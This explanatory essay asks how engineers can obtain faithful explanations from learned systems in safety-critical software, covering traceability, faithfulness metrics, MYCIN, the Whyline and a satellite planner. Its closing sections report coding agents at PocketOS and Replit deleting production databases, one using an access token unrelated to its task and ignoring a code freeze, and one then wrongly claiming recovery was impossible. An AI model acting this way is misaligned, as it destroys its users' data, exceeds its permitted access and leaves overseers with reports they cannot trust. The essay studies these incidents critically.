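# Asking AI systems why they act as they do in safety-critical software

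## What it means to ask a learned system why

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage, such as the programs that control brakes, aircraft and spacecraft thrusters. Traditionally, people wrote all of it as explicit instructions, which an engineer could read to find out why a program had acted as it did. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote, now make some of the decisions in such software and write some of its code. Even when they do both well, the people who must vouch for the result may not have a reason for any particular output. To look for one, researchers can ask the system, compare its answer with records, change the text it reads, or examine the numbers it computes on the way to an output.

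For example, a car with automatic emergency braking might be required to brake when an obstacle is less than 25 metres ahead, but its program contains the line `if distance_m < 15: brake()`. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 17 metres to stop, so this one is still moving at about 22 kilometres per hour when it hits the obstacle. A test can reveal the collision, but not where the 15 came from or whether the same source led to wrong numbers in other routines.

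### The chain from requirement to test

Conventional engineering deals with such questions by keeping records. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires managers of its more critical projects to keep two-way links between requirements, design components, code and verification, and to link requirements to known hazards. Forward links reveal requirements that no code fulfils, and backward links reveal "orphan" elements that have no parent requirement. The team must discuss any orphans and justify those it keeps by adding the missing requirements. With these links, engineers can trace a failed braking test at 20 metres back to the 25-metre requirement and the line of code that contradicts it. *ReqToCode* (2026), a proposal for building the links into the code itself, notes that they degrade unnoticed when requirements, code and tests change separately.

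If a neural network trained on recorded drives decides when to brake instead, no line in it contains the number 15. Its behaviour depends on a large set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace manufacturers, point out that people cannot interpret these weights and so can hardly link them to requirements. They add that structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program its tests exercise, no longer distinguishes good test sets from bad ones, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage.

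Sources disagree somewhat about where the chain breaks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) observes that the "source code" of such a system is its training process and its weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither. It also cites non-determinism, meaning that the same input may produce different outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs as neither random nor unpredictable. Their account seems better for a braking network with frozen weights. An engineer can repeat a test and get the same result, but still have no written rule from which that result follows.

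People want explanations of a system's behaviour for different purposes. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists regulators, accident investigators, courts and insurers alongside the system's users. A regulator deciding on approval may need an account of the whole model before anyone deploys it, while an investigator may need an account of one output after a crash. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, similarly distinguishes projects that must explain accidents afterwards from projects that cannot permit an accident, where the priority may be to predict what the model will do. McDermid and colleagues also caution that a method that shows which features weighed most in a decision describes the model but does not justify the decision. For instance, a developer may accept many false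 detections of pedestrians in order to miss fewer real ones. The developer has to justify that trade-off, though an explanation method can show its consequences.

### A component in the car, or a tool on the desk

A learned system can be a component of safety-critical software or a tool for developing it. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, lists AI inside a safety function separately from AI that helps to design and develop one. The braking network is a component. It runs in the car and makes a new decision at every moment, so its computation has to be safe. A language model, a learned system that produces text or code one small piece at a time, is a tool when it writes the braking routine. The car runs the ordinary code that the model wrote, not the model itself, and engineers can read that code, link it to a requirement and test it.

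With the tool, much of the old chain survives, but the author is missing. A human programmer who typed 15 can say that she misread the specification. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026), which proposes tracing requirements down to single lines of generated code, starts from the premise that the "developer" is now an AI agent that nobody can ask to explain its decisions afterwards. Strictly speaking, anyone can ask the agent and get an answer, but it is hard to know whether that answer has anything to do with how the 15 got there.

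### Three meanings of "why" for one line of code

Suppose the faulty line came from a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and reports on its work. An engineer who asks why may be asking about the code, the agent's actions or the model's computation, and each question requires different evidence.

Reading and running the code shows why the car brakes too late, no matter who wrote it. With an obstacle at 20 metres, the condition is false, so the car does not brake. Asking a language model to read the code is a poor substitute for running it, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated. The researchers wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each: one in which the names and comments matched the code, one with a misleading name or comment, and one in which the code itself had changed. Four models then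 predicted the functions' outputs and wrote tests for them. Conflicts between the words and the code significantly reduced correctness in both tasks, and all four models frequently followed the misleading words. A comment such as "brake below 25 metres" above the faulty line could therefore lead a model to report that the car brakes at 20 metres. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers kept only conflicts that affected at least one of them, so the experiment shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is in ordinary work.

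A log can show which files an agent opened, which commands it ran and whether it ran the tests before reporting success. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) builds its explanations only from such logs, so its method works with agents of any internal design. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared logs with attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Attribution gave stable rankings on a simple classification task, but it could not reliably identify which constraint a failed agent run had violated. A checklist applied to the log could. Agents tracked the task's state inconsistently 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. Another language model filled in the checklists without being told how the runs had ended, so the figures depend on that model's reading of the logs. The team also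 warns that an agent's written reasoning is a self-report, and recommends comparing each stated intention with the corresponding action and its result.

A log shows the order of events, but order alone doesn't establish cause. The agent may have opened an outdated specification containing the value 15, listed a folder, and then written the line. To find out whether the old specification mattered, someone has to replay the run with that step changed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how easily such a replay can mislead. Its test case is an artificial chain of four steps: a lookup that decides the outcome, a step that acts on it, and two idle steps with no influence. If every step after the change makes its random choices afresh, the idle step before the lookup appears to have exactly the same effect as the lookup, −0.50 on an outcome between 0 and 1, because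 the replay redraws the lookup too. If the replay reuses the original run's random choices, the measured effect of the idle steps drops to exactly zero. But in about one run in ten, the lookup's measured effect is also zero, because its direct influence and its influence through the later step cancel out. To support claims about causes, a log must therefore record the random draws as well as the actions. Mahale derived these results for a known structure and has not yet run the planned experiment on a live system.

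Neither the code nor the log shows why the model produced 15 and not 25. The same line could come from the outdated specification, from a value common in the training data, or from a confusion of units. The log narrows the possibilities by showing what text the model received, but it doesn't show how the model's internal computation used that text.

### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model first splits its input into tokens, the short pieces of text it works with. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and refines the list through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding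 program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This process produced the 15 in the braking routine. Just before the program picked that token, the model may have given "15" a probability of 0.6 and "25" a probability of 0.3.

Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model generates this reasoning by the same process as the rest of its output, then predicts later tokens from text that includes it, so the reasoning can shape the code that follows. Everything else in the prompt can shape the code too, and nothing in the mechanism forces the reasoning to mention what made the difference. A self-explanation, a system's own statement of why it did something, has the same limitation. According to Lincroft and colleagues, each run of the model can draw only on the trained weights and the text in the prompt. The model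 predicts its reply to "why 15?" from that material, and the reply may or may not match what happened when the model wrote the line.

To get beyond the model's own words, researchers either read its activations or intervene, which means deliberately changing an input, a text or an internal value to see what changes in the output. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of models working as coding agents. The probe could predict better than chance whether the current code passed its tests and how edits up to roughly 25 steps ahead would turn out. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

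Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the change in that sentence. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere. One could do the same with two braking prompts that differ only in whether a comment mentions 15 or 25. Abdelsalam and colleagues patched activations this way for their conflicting Python functions. When the models predicted outputs, the influence was at the altered words in the early layers, then at a few intermediate tokens, and finally at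 the end of the prompt in the late layers.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

If asked about the number, the agent might reply that it chose a short distance to avoid needless braking in dense traffic. An engineer could well find this sensible. But if the file contained an outdated comment with the value 15, and the model writes 25 without that comment, the reply is plausible but unfaithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the output. Most later work takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), though they credit earlier authors for the terms. The answer "I copied the value from the comment" would be faithful. It would also admit an error, and it would be more useful for repairing the code.

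Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. They also conclude from the definitions that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, though many evaluations had used them to do so. Raters need the explanation because they don't understand the model, so they can only report how convincing the explanation is.

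Better user decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

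Any explanation simplifies, so it must fail on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between models, tasks, or regions of the input. An explanation method that is faithful to the braking network on dry roads in daylight could be good enough to support claims about those conditions only.

### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

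Nobody can directly observe a model's "true reasoning" and compare an explanation with it, so researchers use indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that established tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

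Three of the tests are enough to show this. Let s(x) be a model's score for its output on the input x. An explanation either gives each part of the input a weight or selects some parts, R, as important.

- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in score that the weights predict and the change that occurs when someone alters the input. Low values are good.
- Sufficiency is s(x) − s(only R), the loss of score when only the selected parts remain. Low values are good.
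- Comprehensiveness is s(x) − s(without R), the loss when the selected parts disappear. High values are good.

The proof uses an input with four features and a score of 20. The features can stand for four parts of the braking prompt, and the score for the strength of the model's preference for 15. Removing the parts one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation A gives the parts these weights. Explanation B puts the most weight on parts 2 and 3, and explanation C puts the most on parts 3 and 4.

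| Explanation | Top two parts | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. It can happen when two comments in the file both mention 15 and either alone would lead the model to write it. An explanation that names only one of them scores perfectly on sufficiency but zero on comprehensiveness, because with that comment removed, the other still leads the model to write 15.

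Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight such tests and sort them into three families. The first checks whether the weights predict or track changes in the score. The second checks whether disturbing the important parts changes the score. The third checks whether the important parts support the score by themselves, or whether disturbing the remaining parts leaves it unchanged. They read the tests as sharing one idea of accuracy but applying it to different claims, since "these parts matter" can mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. This reading is persuasive for these eight tests, but much of the agreement is built in, because the framework admits only tests that compare a model's scores on different inputs. The paper also mentions a rival view, that an explanation is faithful only if the internal computation runs through it. Someone who wants to know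 how a model arrived at 15 may have this view in mind.

If the tests measure different claims, choosing among them means deciding which claim the explanation has to support. Shanklin and colleagues base this choice on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with a method that divides joint effects evenly among the factors involved. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while a late payment adds 3 and frequent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method credits the first two factors with 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy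 use would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. Even division can be reasonable for assigning responsibility, but it is less useful to an applicant looking for an error to correct.

The same applies to the braking routine. An investigator who wants to keep the error from recurring needs a test of dependence, which shows which change to the prompt would have altered the number. A reviewer who wants to know whether the outdated comment could by itself produce the same error in another project needs a test of sufficiency. The paper covers only weights and selected parts of an input, so explanations written in sentences need separate tests.

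### Scores for a detector

Some methods flag code that is probably wrong without giving a reason. Recall, precision and F1 are standard measures of how well they do this. If 50 of 1,000 generated braking routines have a wrong threshold, the base rate, the share of all routines that are faulty, is 5%. Suppose a detector flags 40 of the 50 faulty routines and, by mistake, 95 of the 950 sound ones. Its recall, the share of faulty routines that it catches, is 40/50, or 0.80. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 40/135, or about 0.30. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.43 here.

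If half of the 1,000 routines are faulty, and the detector still catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it flags 400 faulty and 50 sound routines. Precision rises to 0.89 and F1 to 0.84, although the detector is no better. Even a detector that flags everything reaches an F1 of 0.67 on this evenly split set, compared with less than 0.10 at the 5% base rate. Results from a balanced test set can therefore look far better than the same detector's results in a project where most code is sound.

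AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence. Most detectors score each routine and flag those above a threshold, and AUROC measures the ranking over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty routine scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe of Silva and colleagues reached up to 0.83 for code correctness, meaning it ranked at best about 83 of every 100 such pairs correctly. An engineer deciding which routines to recheck still needs to choose a threshold and know its precision and recall at her own project's base rate.

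## Systems that answer from the rules they ran: MYCIN, the Whyline and a mission planner

An engineer who gets an explanation from a language model has to test whether it is faithful. Some other programs make that test largely unnecessary because they build the explanation from the same rules, records or constraints that determined the decision.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program, advised physicians on identifying infections and choosing drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules obtained from experts, and each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number representing the strength of the evidence. To identify an organism, the program looked up the rules that could identify it and checked whether their conditions held. If a condition was unknown, the program either made it a new goal and looked up the rules for it, or asked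 the physician.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how MYCIN recorded this work in a "history tree", which contained every goal, the rules tried for it and, where a rule failed, the condition that made it fail. In one consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program moves one level up the tree and prints the rule that prompted the question. The organism is already known to be a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the infection began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY moves up to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree instead. For the organism's use of oxygen, the program prints the number of the rule that determined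 it, and for the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the physician's earlier answer.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a physician asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it retrieved the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and printed the condition that had failed. The rule required a round organism, and this one was a rod.

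MYCIN also took the wording of its explanations from its rules. Developers built the rules from 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate a rule by filling in the blanks. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, WHY grew out of a debugging command that displayed the current rule as program code. A later survey of 200 physicians found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for such a system.

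The guarantee of faithfulness did not cover the interpreter, the code that chose and applied the rules. Scott and colleagues note that the explanation routines read the rules but not the interpreter. Programmers had written their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines, so changing one without the other could have made the explanations wrong.

### The Whyline: questions about a recorded run

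Most programs are not collections of if-then rules, but a tool can record what they do and answer questions from the recording. Amy Ko and Brad Myers of Carnegie Mellon University built the Whyline to do this. *Designing the Whyline* (2004) introduced it for Alice, a programming environment for 3D animations. Ko and Myers had found that 68% of Alice programmers' questions were about why something didn't happen. Ordinary debuggers make programmers choose which code to inspect, and *Debugging Reinvented* (2008) reports that developers' initial guesses about a cause were wrong almost 90% of the time.

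The 2008 version, for Java, inserts recording instructions into a program as the program loads, then saves the calls, assignments, branches and values of a run. The developer then picks a moment in the recorded output, clicks on something on the screen and chooses a question from a menu. To answer a "why did" question, the tool works backwards through data dependencies, which connect a value to the steps that computed it, and control dependencies, which connect a step to the condition or call that let it run. In one example, a drawing program paints a line in the wrong colour, and the dependencies lead to code that sets the amount of blue from the green slider.

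A "why didn't" question has no recorded event to start from, so the tool starts from the line of code that would have produced the missing event. It checks whether the line ran after all, whether anything called the function containing it, whether an error made the program skip it, and whether a condition sent the program down a different branch. If the condition never ran, the tool repeats these checks on it.

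Consider this braking controller, with the system switched on and an obstacle 20 metres ahead:

```
1  distance_m = radar.read()
2  limit_m = 15
3  if system_on:
4      if distance_m < limit_m:
5          brake()
```

Why didn't the brake fire? Line 5 never ran, although the program reached the function that contains it. Line 5 depends on the condition in line 4, which ran and was false. Line 4's data dependencies lead to the two values it compared, 20 from the radar in line 1 and 15 from line 2. The answer is therefore that 20 is not less than 15, and it includes where both numbers came from. If the system had been off, line 4 would not have run either, and the same procedure would have moved up to line 3 and found the cause there.

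This recording shows which values each step used, whereas a coding agent's log shows only the order of its steps. The answer still does not identify the right repair, because a limit of 25 would have made the brake fire, but so would a faulty radar reading of 10. Ko and Myers describe "why didn't" answers as sets of potential explanations from which the developer has to choose. Their prototype covers only graphics, text and error messages, so someone would first have to define a brake command as a kind of output.

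Ko and Myers tested the Whyline in three studies and reported the last in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009).

| Study | Task | With the Whyline | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Build a Pac-Man game in 90 minutes | 5 people, on average 3.2 of 6 parts done | 4 people, on average 2.25 parts done |
| 2008 | Find the colour bug in a 500-line drawing program | 9 people, mostly novices, median 4 minutes | 18 self-described experts, median 10 minutes |
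| 2009 | Find the cause of an easier bug in a 150,000-line program | 10 of 10 succeeded | 3 of 10 succeeded |
| 2009 | Find the cause of a harder bug in the same program | 4 of 10 succeeded | 0 of 10 succeeded |

In the 2004 study, six identical debugging problems came up in both groups, and people with the Whyline solved them 7.8 times as fast on average. But the researchers kept improving the tool between sessions, and the comparison group came from an earlier study. The 2008 comparison also relied on an earlier group. The 2009 experiment is better evidence because all 20 participants were master's students in software engineering, and both groups used the same interface except that one had the Whyline's questions and the other a conventional debugger. But neither group could edit the program, which may have handicapped the people without the Whyline, since changing code to see what happens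 is a common strategy.

Participants in the 2009 experiment asked almost no "why didn't" questions, and some of those they did ask took up to a minute to answer. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence for "why did" questions than for "why didn't" questions, the kind an engineer would ask about the brake.

### Why the planner left a task out

A scheduling program searches for the most valuable plan that violates no constraint, rather than working through a chain of rules. A record of the search would mostly show combinations it tried and discarded. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) instead derives explanations from the constraints, for a program that plans which images Earth observation satellites should take. These explanations, called certificates, are faithful to the constraints but not to the path of the search.

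When an operator asks why an order is missing from the plan, the system requires the plan to include it and runs the solver again. If a plan still exists, the order was possible but would have lowered the mission's value, and the certificate lists the orders it would displace and the value lost. If no plan exists, the system removes the other constraints one at a time and puts each one back only if removing it makes the order possible. The remaining constraints form a minimal infeasible subset, which means that they conflict as a set but removing any one of them would resolve the conflict.

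Khan sets three requirements for such an explanation:

- Soundness: every listed constraint belongs to the planner's model, the listed constraints together rule out the order, and each of them is necessary for that result.
- Minimality: no smaller selection from the list would rule out the order.
- Completeness: the list contains everything needed to prove that the order is impossible.

In the test case, three satellites share one ground station on Svalbard. Two never pass within its range, so they cannot send images down. The third can, but it has only 1.6 gigabytes of free storage and each image needs 1.8. Seven of the ten orders are impossible, and three of those could use either type of satellite. For these three, removing the cloud limits changes nothing, so the system discards those limits as an explanation. Removing the storage limit lets the third satellite take the image, and removing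 the downlink requirement lets one of the others take it, so the system keeps both constraints on the list.

Khan compared the certificates with an after-the-fact explainer, which inspects the finished plan, picks the most promising satellite pass for each order and reports what blocks it. For two of the seven orders, it listed a missing downlink although lack of storage was enough to block them, so an operator who arranged another ground contact would have gained nothing. For the three orders with two joint causes, it listed only the missing downlink. Khan considers these omissions the more consequential error and warns that incomplete explanations lead to corrections without effect. But by his own account, removing either obstacle would have made these three orders possible, so arranging another ground contact would have worked, and the operator would only have overlooked the other solution.

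Khan used the certificates as the correct answers, so nothing could score higher than them in this comparison. In a separate, more informative check, he changed the test case as each certificate suggested, and all seven orders became possible. The results also stayed the same across eight random seeds for the solver. However, he tested correctness on only this one case, and no operators took part.

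A list that is complete in this sense can still omit obstacles. Suppose an order misses its deadline and also needs more storage than any satellite has. Either problem alone rules it out. If the system tries removing the storage limit first, the order is still impossible because of the deadline, so the system discards the storage limit and lists only the deadline. An operator who extends the deadline will then find the order rejected again. The same difficulty arose with the two comments that each lead a model to write 15, but here it affects an explanation that meets all three requirements.

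The computation is also slow for large plans. The seven certificates took 0.44 seconds in total, but with 200 orders and 10 satellites, each certificate took about 11 seconds and the whole batch took 14 minutes.

### What the rules leave out

An explanation can accurately report the rule a system used without giving any reason to believe the rule. Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that he discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the program did not contain this reason and could only print the rule.

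Some of what MYCIN printed even misled readers about why a rule included a condition. Clancey cites a rule that requires a patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The developers assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age condition so that the program would not ask about them, not because age is medical evidence. The order of the questions could be equally uninformative, because the program tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them.

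The Whyline has a similar limit. It can lead an engineer to `limit_m = 15`, but the requirement of 25 metres is not in the program. In the 2009 experiment, Ko and Myers saw that the tool helped people find the faulty code but often did not help them understand what was wrong with it. They attribute this to the tool lacking information about what the program is supposed to do. *Tracers for debugging and program exploration* (2026), a survey, describes another use of recordings, which is to compare a failed run with a successful one. That would not reveal the requirement either. In a successful run the brake fires for an obstacle at 10 metres, and the only relevant difference from the failed run is the distance.

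A constraint model can also contain factual errors. If someone enters the wrong storage capacity for a satellite, the certificate will list a limit that does not exist. *WhyFlow* (2025) helps users find similar errors in the analysis of how data moves through a program that uses outside libraries. When a library's source code is missing, the analysis relies on a simplified model of that library. Users can ask "why" and "why not" questions about the data flow to help them find the model that produced a false or missing path.

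Preece (2018) notes in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that rule traces also become harder to understand as the chains of rules grow, and that MYCIN's were fairly short because its search space was small. The Java Whyline recorded 35 million events while a compiler processed 2,810 lines of code, which took 17 seconds with recording and 2 without. Ko and Myers keep the answers readable by showing causes only on request and collapsing code that the developer did not write. They consider the method impractical for runs of more than a few minutes, so on a car it would have to be limited to short stretches of driving.

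### Why a recorded neural network is not an explanation

An engineer can record every step of a neural network as well. Suppose a tiny one receives a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 17 metres per second, computes two intermediate values, A and B, and brakes if its final score is above zero:

- A = max(0, −0.11 × 20 + 0.21 × 17 + 0.4) = 1.77
- B = max(0, 0.09 × 20 + 0.05 × 17 − 0.3) = 2.35
- score = 1.3 × A − 0.9 × B − 0.4 ≈ −0.21

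The car does not brake, because −0.21 is below zero. This record is complete, but A and B do not correspond to anything an engineer has named. There is also no faulty line. A large enough change to any one of the nine learned numbers would have made the car brake.

Following dependencies backwards doesn't narrow the search either, because each output of a typical network depends on nearly all the inputs and weights. In an ordinary program, the same method leads to a few lines out of thousands. An engineer could write the network's arithmetic as constraints, add the requirement that the car brake, and compute a minimal set of constraints that conflict, but the result would be a list of equations like those above.

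In all three systems, people supplied the meaning in advance. MYCIN's developers wrote an English template for each basic function. The Whyline takes its wording from the names in the code, and Ko and Myers concede that cryptic names make its questions cryptic too. Khan labelled every constraint with a category that operators know, such as storage or cloud. Training attaches no such labels to a neural network's weights, and Preece concludes that a set of weights is unlikely to inform anyone, whereas a rule trace might inform a user. Researchers have tried to recover readable steps from networks, but they then have to test whether those steps match what the network did.

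If a coding agent wrote the braking controller, the Whyline's answer would still end at line 2. The 15 on that line would have come from a computation in a language model, which has billions of learned numbers instead of nine.

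## The PocketOS deletion: asking a coding agent why it acted

The simplest way to try to find out why a language model did something is to ask it. Jer Crane did so in April 2026, after a coding agent deleted the production database at his company, PocketOS, which held the live data its customers were using. He published the agent's reply and called it a confession.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The software is not safety-critical, and the firms lost bookings when the data was deleted. The case still bears on safety-critical work because a coding agent on a braking project could also run commands with whatever access it found. It could delete test records, or overwrite the distance at which the car brakes. Investigators could then ask the agent why it did so, and would have to decide how much to trust its answer.

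### Who vouches for which facts

The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to April 24. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

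Railway has confirmed the part of the deletion that it could see. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and reports that the access token was valid. Railway's API carried out such deletions immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Crane wrote that every Railway access token had full authority, but Abdelwahab describes narrower kinds and concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were gone because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says they had only become invisible in the interface, and that Railway kept further copies elsewhere. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports Railway's chief executive as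 saying that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane.

| Source | What rests on it |
|---|---|
| Railway | A valid command deleted the production volume; the access token gave access to the whole account; the data came back |
| Crane | The agent was working in staging and met a credential mismatch; the deletion took nine seconds; the agent's instructions contained the rules it later quoted |
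| The agent's reply alone | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging; it did not check the volume or read Railway's documentation |

The source of the stated motive is harder to identify. Crane may well have taken it from the agent's reply, since he puts the word "fix" in quotation marks and the agent used the same word. Abdelwahab repeats the motive, although Railway received the command but not the reasoning before it.

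Even the order of events is uncertain. In Crane's version, the agent decided on the deletion and then looked for an access token. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a proposal for grading the evidence behind losses that involve AI, retells his account with the search first. If that order is right, finding a powerful access token may have led the agent to consider deleting something. Crane's post includes the command and the reply but not the earlier part of the session, which would settle the order.

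### What the agent wrote

The agent began its reply with a rule in capitals, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and an admission that it had guessed. It then quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and finally listed four failings under the claim "I violated every principle I was given". Crane reports that the rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project.

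The deletion was not a git command, however. The agent stretched the rule to cover it by calling the deletion far worse than the git commands the rule names. In its reply, the agent also did not mention the access token, without which the command would have failed, or the missing confirmation step. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect a chatbot in this position to divide the blame accurately. On this evidence the doubt is justified, since the agent took all the blame and left out what Crane and Railway each later criticised or repaired.

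Anyone who had read the rules and the session, and knew how it ended, could have listed the same four failings without knowing how the model chose the command.

### How the model produces an answer

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the following happens:

1. The program around the model puts together one long text. It contains the standing rules, the conversation, the commands with their results and, at the end, the new question.
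2. The model generates the reply from this text token by token, with the same weights it used during the task.
3. Each sentence of the reply influences the next. After "I guessed", a sentence such as "I didn't verify" is a likely continuation.

The model keeps no separate memory of its motives between the action and the question, but its earlier computation is not entirely lost. In the usual design, the activations at each point depend only on the text up to that point. If that text is unchanged, the model recomputes almost the same activations for the moment before the command and can use them when it answers. The reply still may not report them, because the model could instead infer a plausible explanation from the visible commands. Only experiments on introspection can show whether models ever report these activations.

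Programs often replace the early part of a long session with a summary, so the model may no longer have the original text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails. She attributed this to a summary that had dropped her instruction to wait for approval. When asked why it acted, a model that relies on such a summary cannot cite the instruction it failed to follow.

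*Bad Vibes* (2026) objects to the word "confession" because the model only answered a question, and its weights stay frozen, so admitting guilt cannot change it.

The question also influences the answer. "Why did you do it?" implies that there was a reason, so the reply is more likely to supply one than to say there was none. Tone matters too. Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that models tend to match the way a user writes, and that their own earlier messages strongly influence the next one. This is consistent with a session in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions. A developer cursed the agent in capitals because its changes were about to delete a set of user accounts "AGAIN". In its next message, the agent used the capitalised "AGAIN" twice and wrote that it needed to "STOP". Crane does not give the exact wording of his question,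 so we can't tell how much of the reply's self-reproach came from him. The capitals at the start of the reply could simply come from the rule.

### The Replit agent's false claim about recovery

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a company run by Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), the agent first reported that the database "appears empty" and that something must have happened since his last login. It also wrote that it had violated his directive. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the agent's first response as a denial.

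The agent also told Lemkin that it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier state. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. Hackaday had reported as fact that Replit had no rollback features.

Lemkin could test the claim about the rollback because it concerned something outside the model, but he had no comparable way to test the agent's account of its own conduct. At PocketOS, Railway's documentation and interface led to the mistaken belief that the data was gone, so false reports about recovery can also come from sources other than a language model.

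### The case against asking

In an Ars Technica article of August 2025, the journalist Benj Edwards used the Replit case to argue that people should not ask chatbots about their mistakes. He argued that a language model has no stable self to look back on its actions. It generates text from patterns in its training data and from its prompt, and it often has no information about the software around it, such as whether a platform can restore a database. A worried question also makes the model more likely to confirm the worry.

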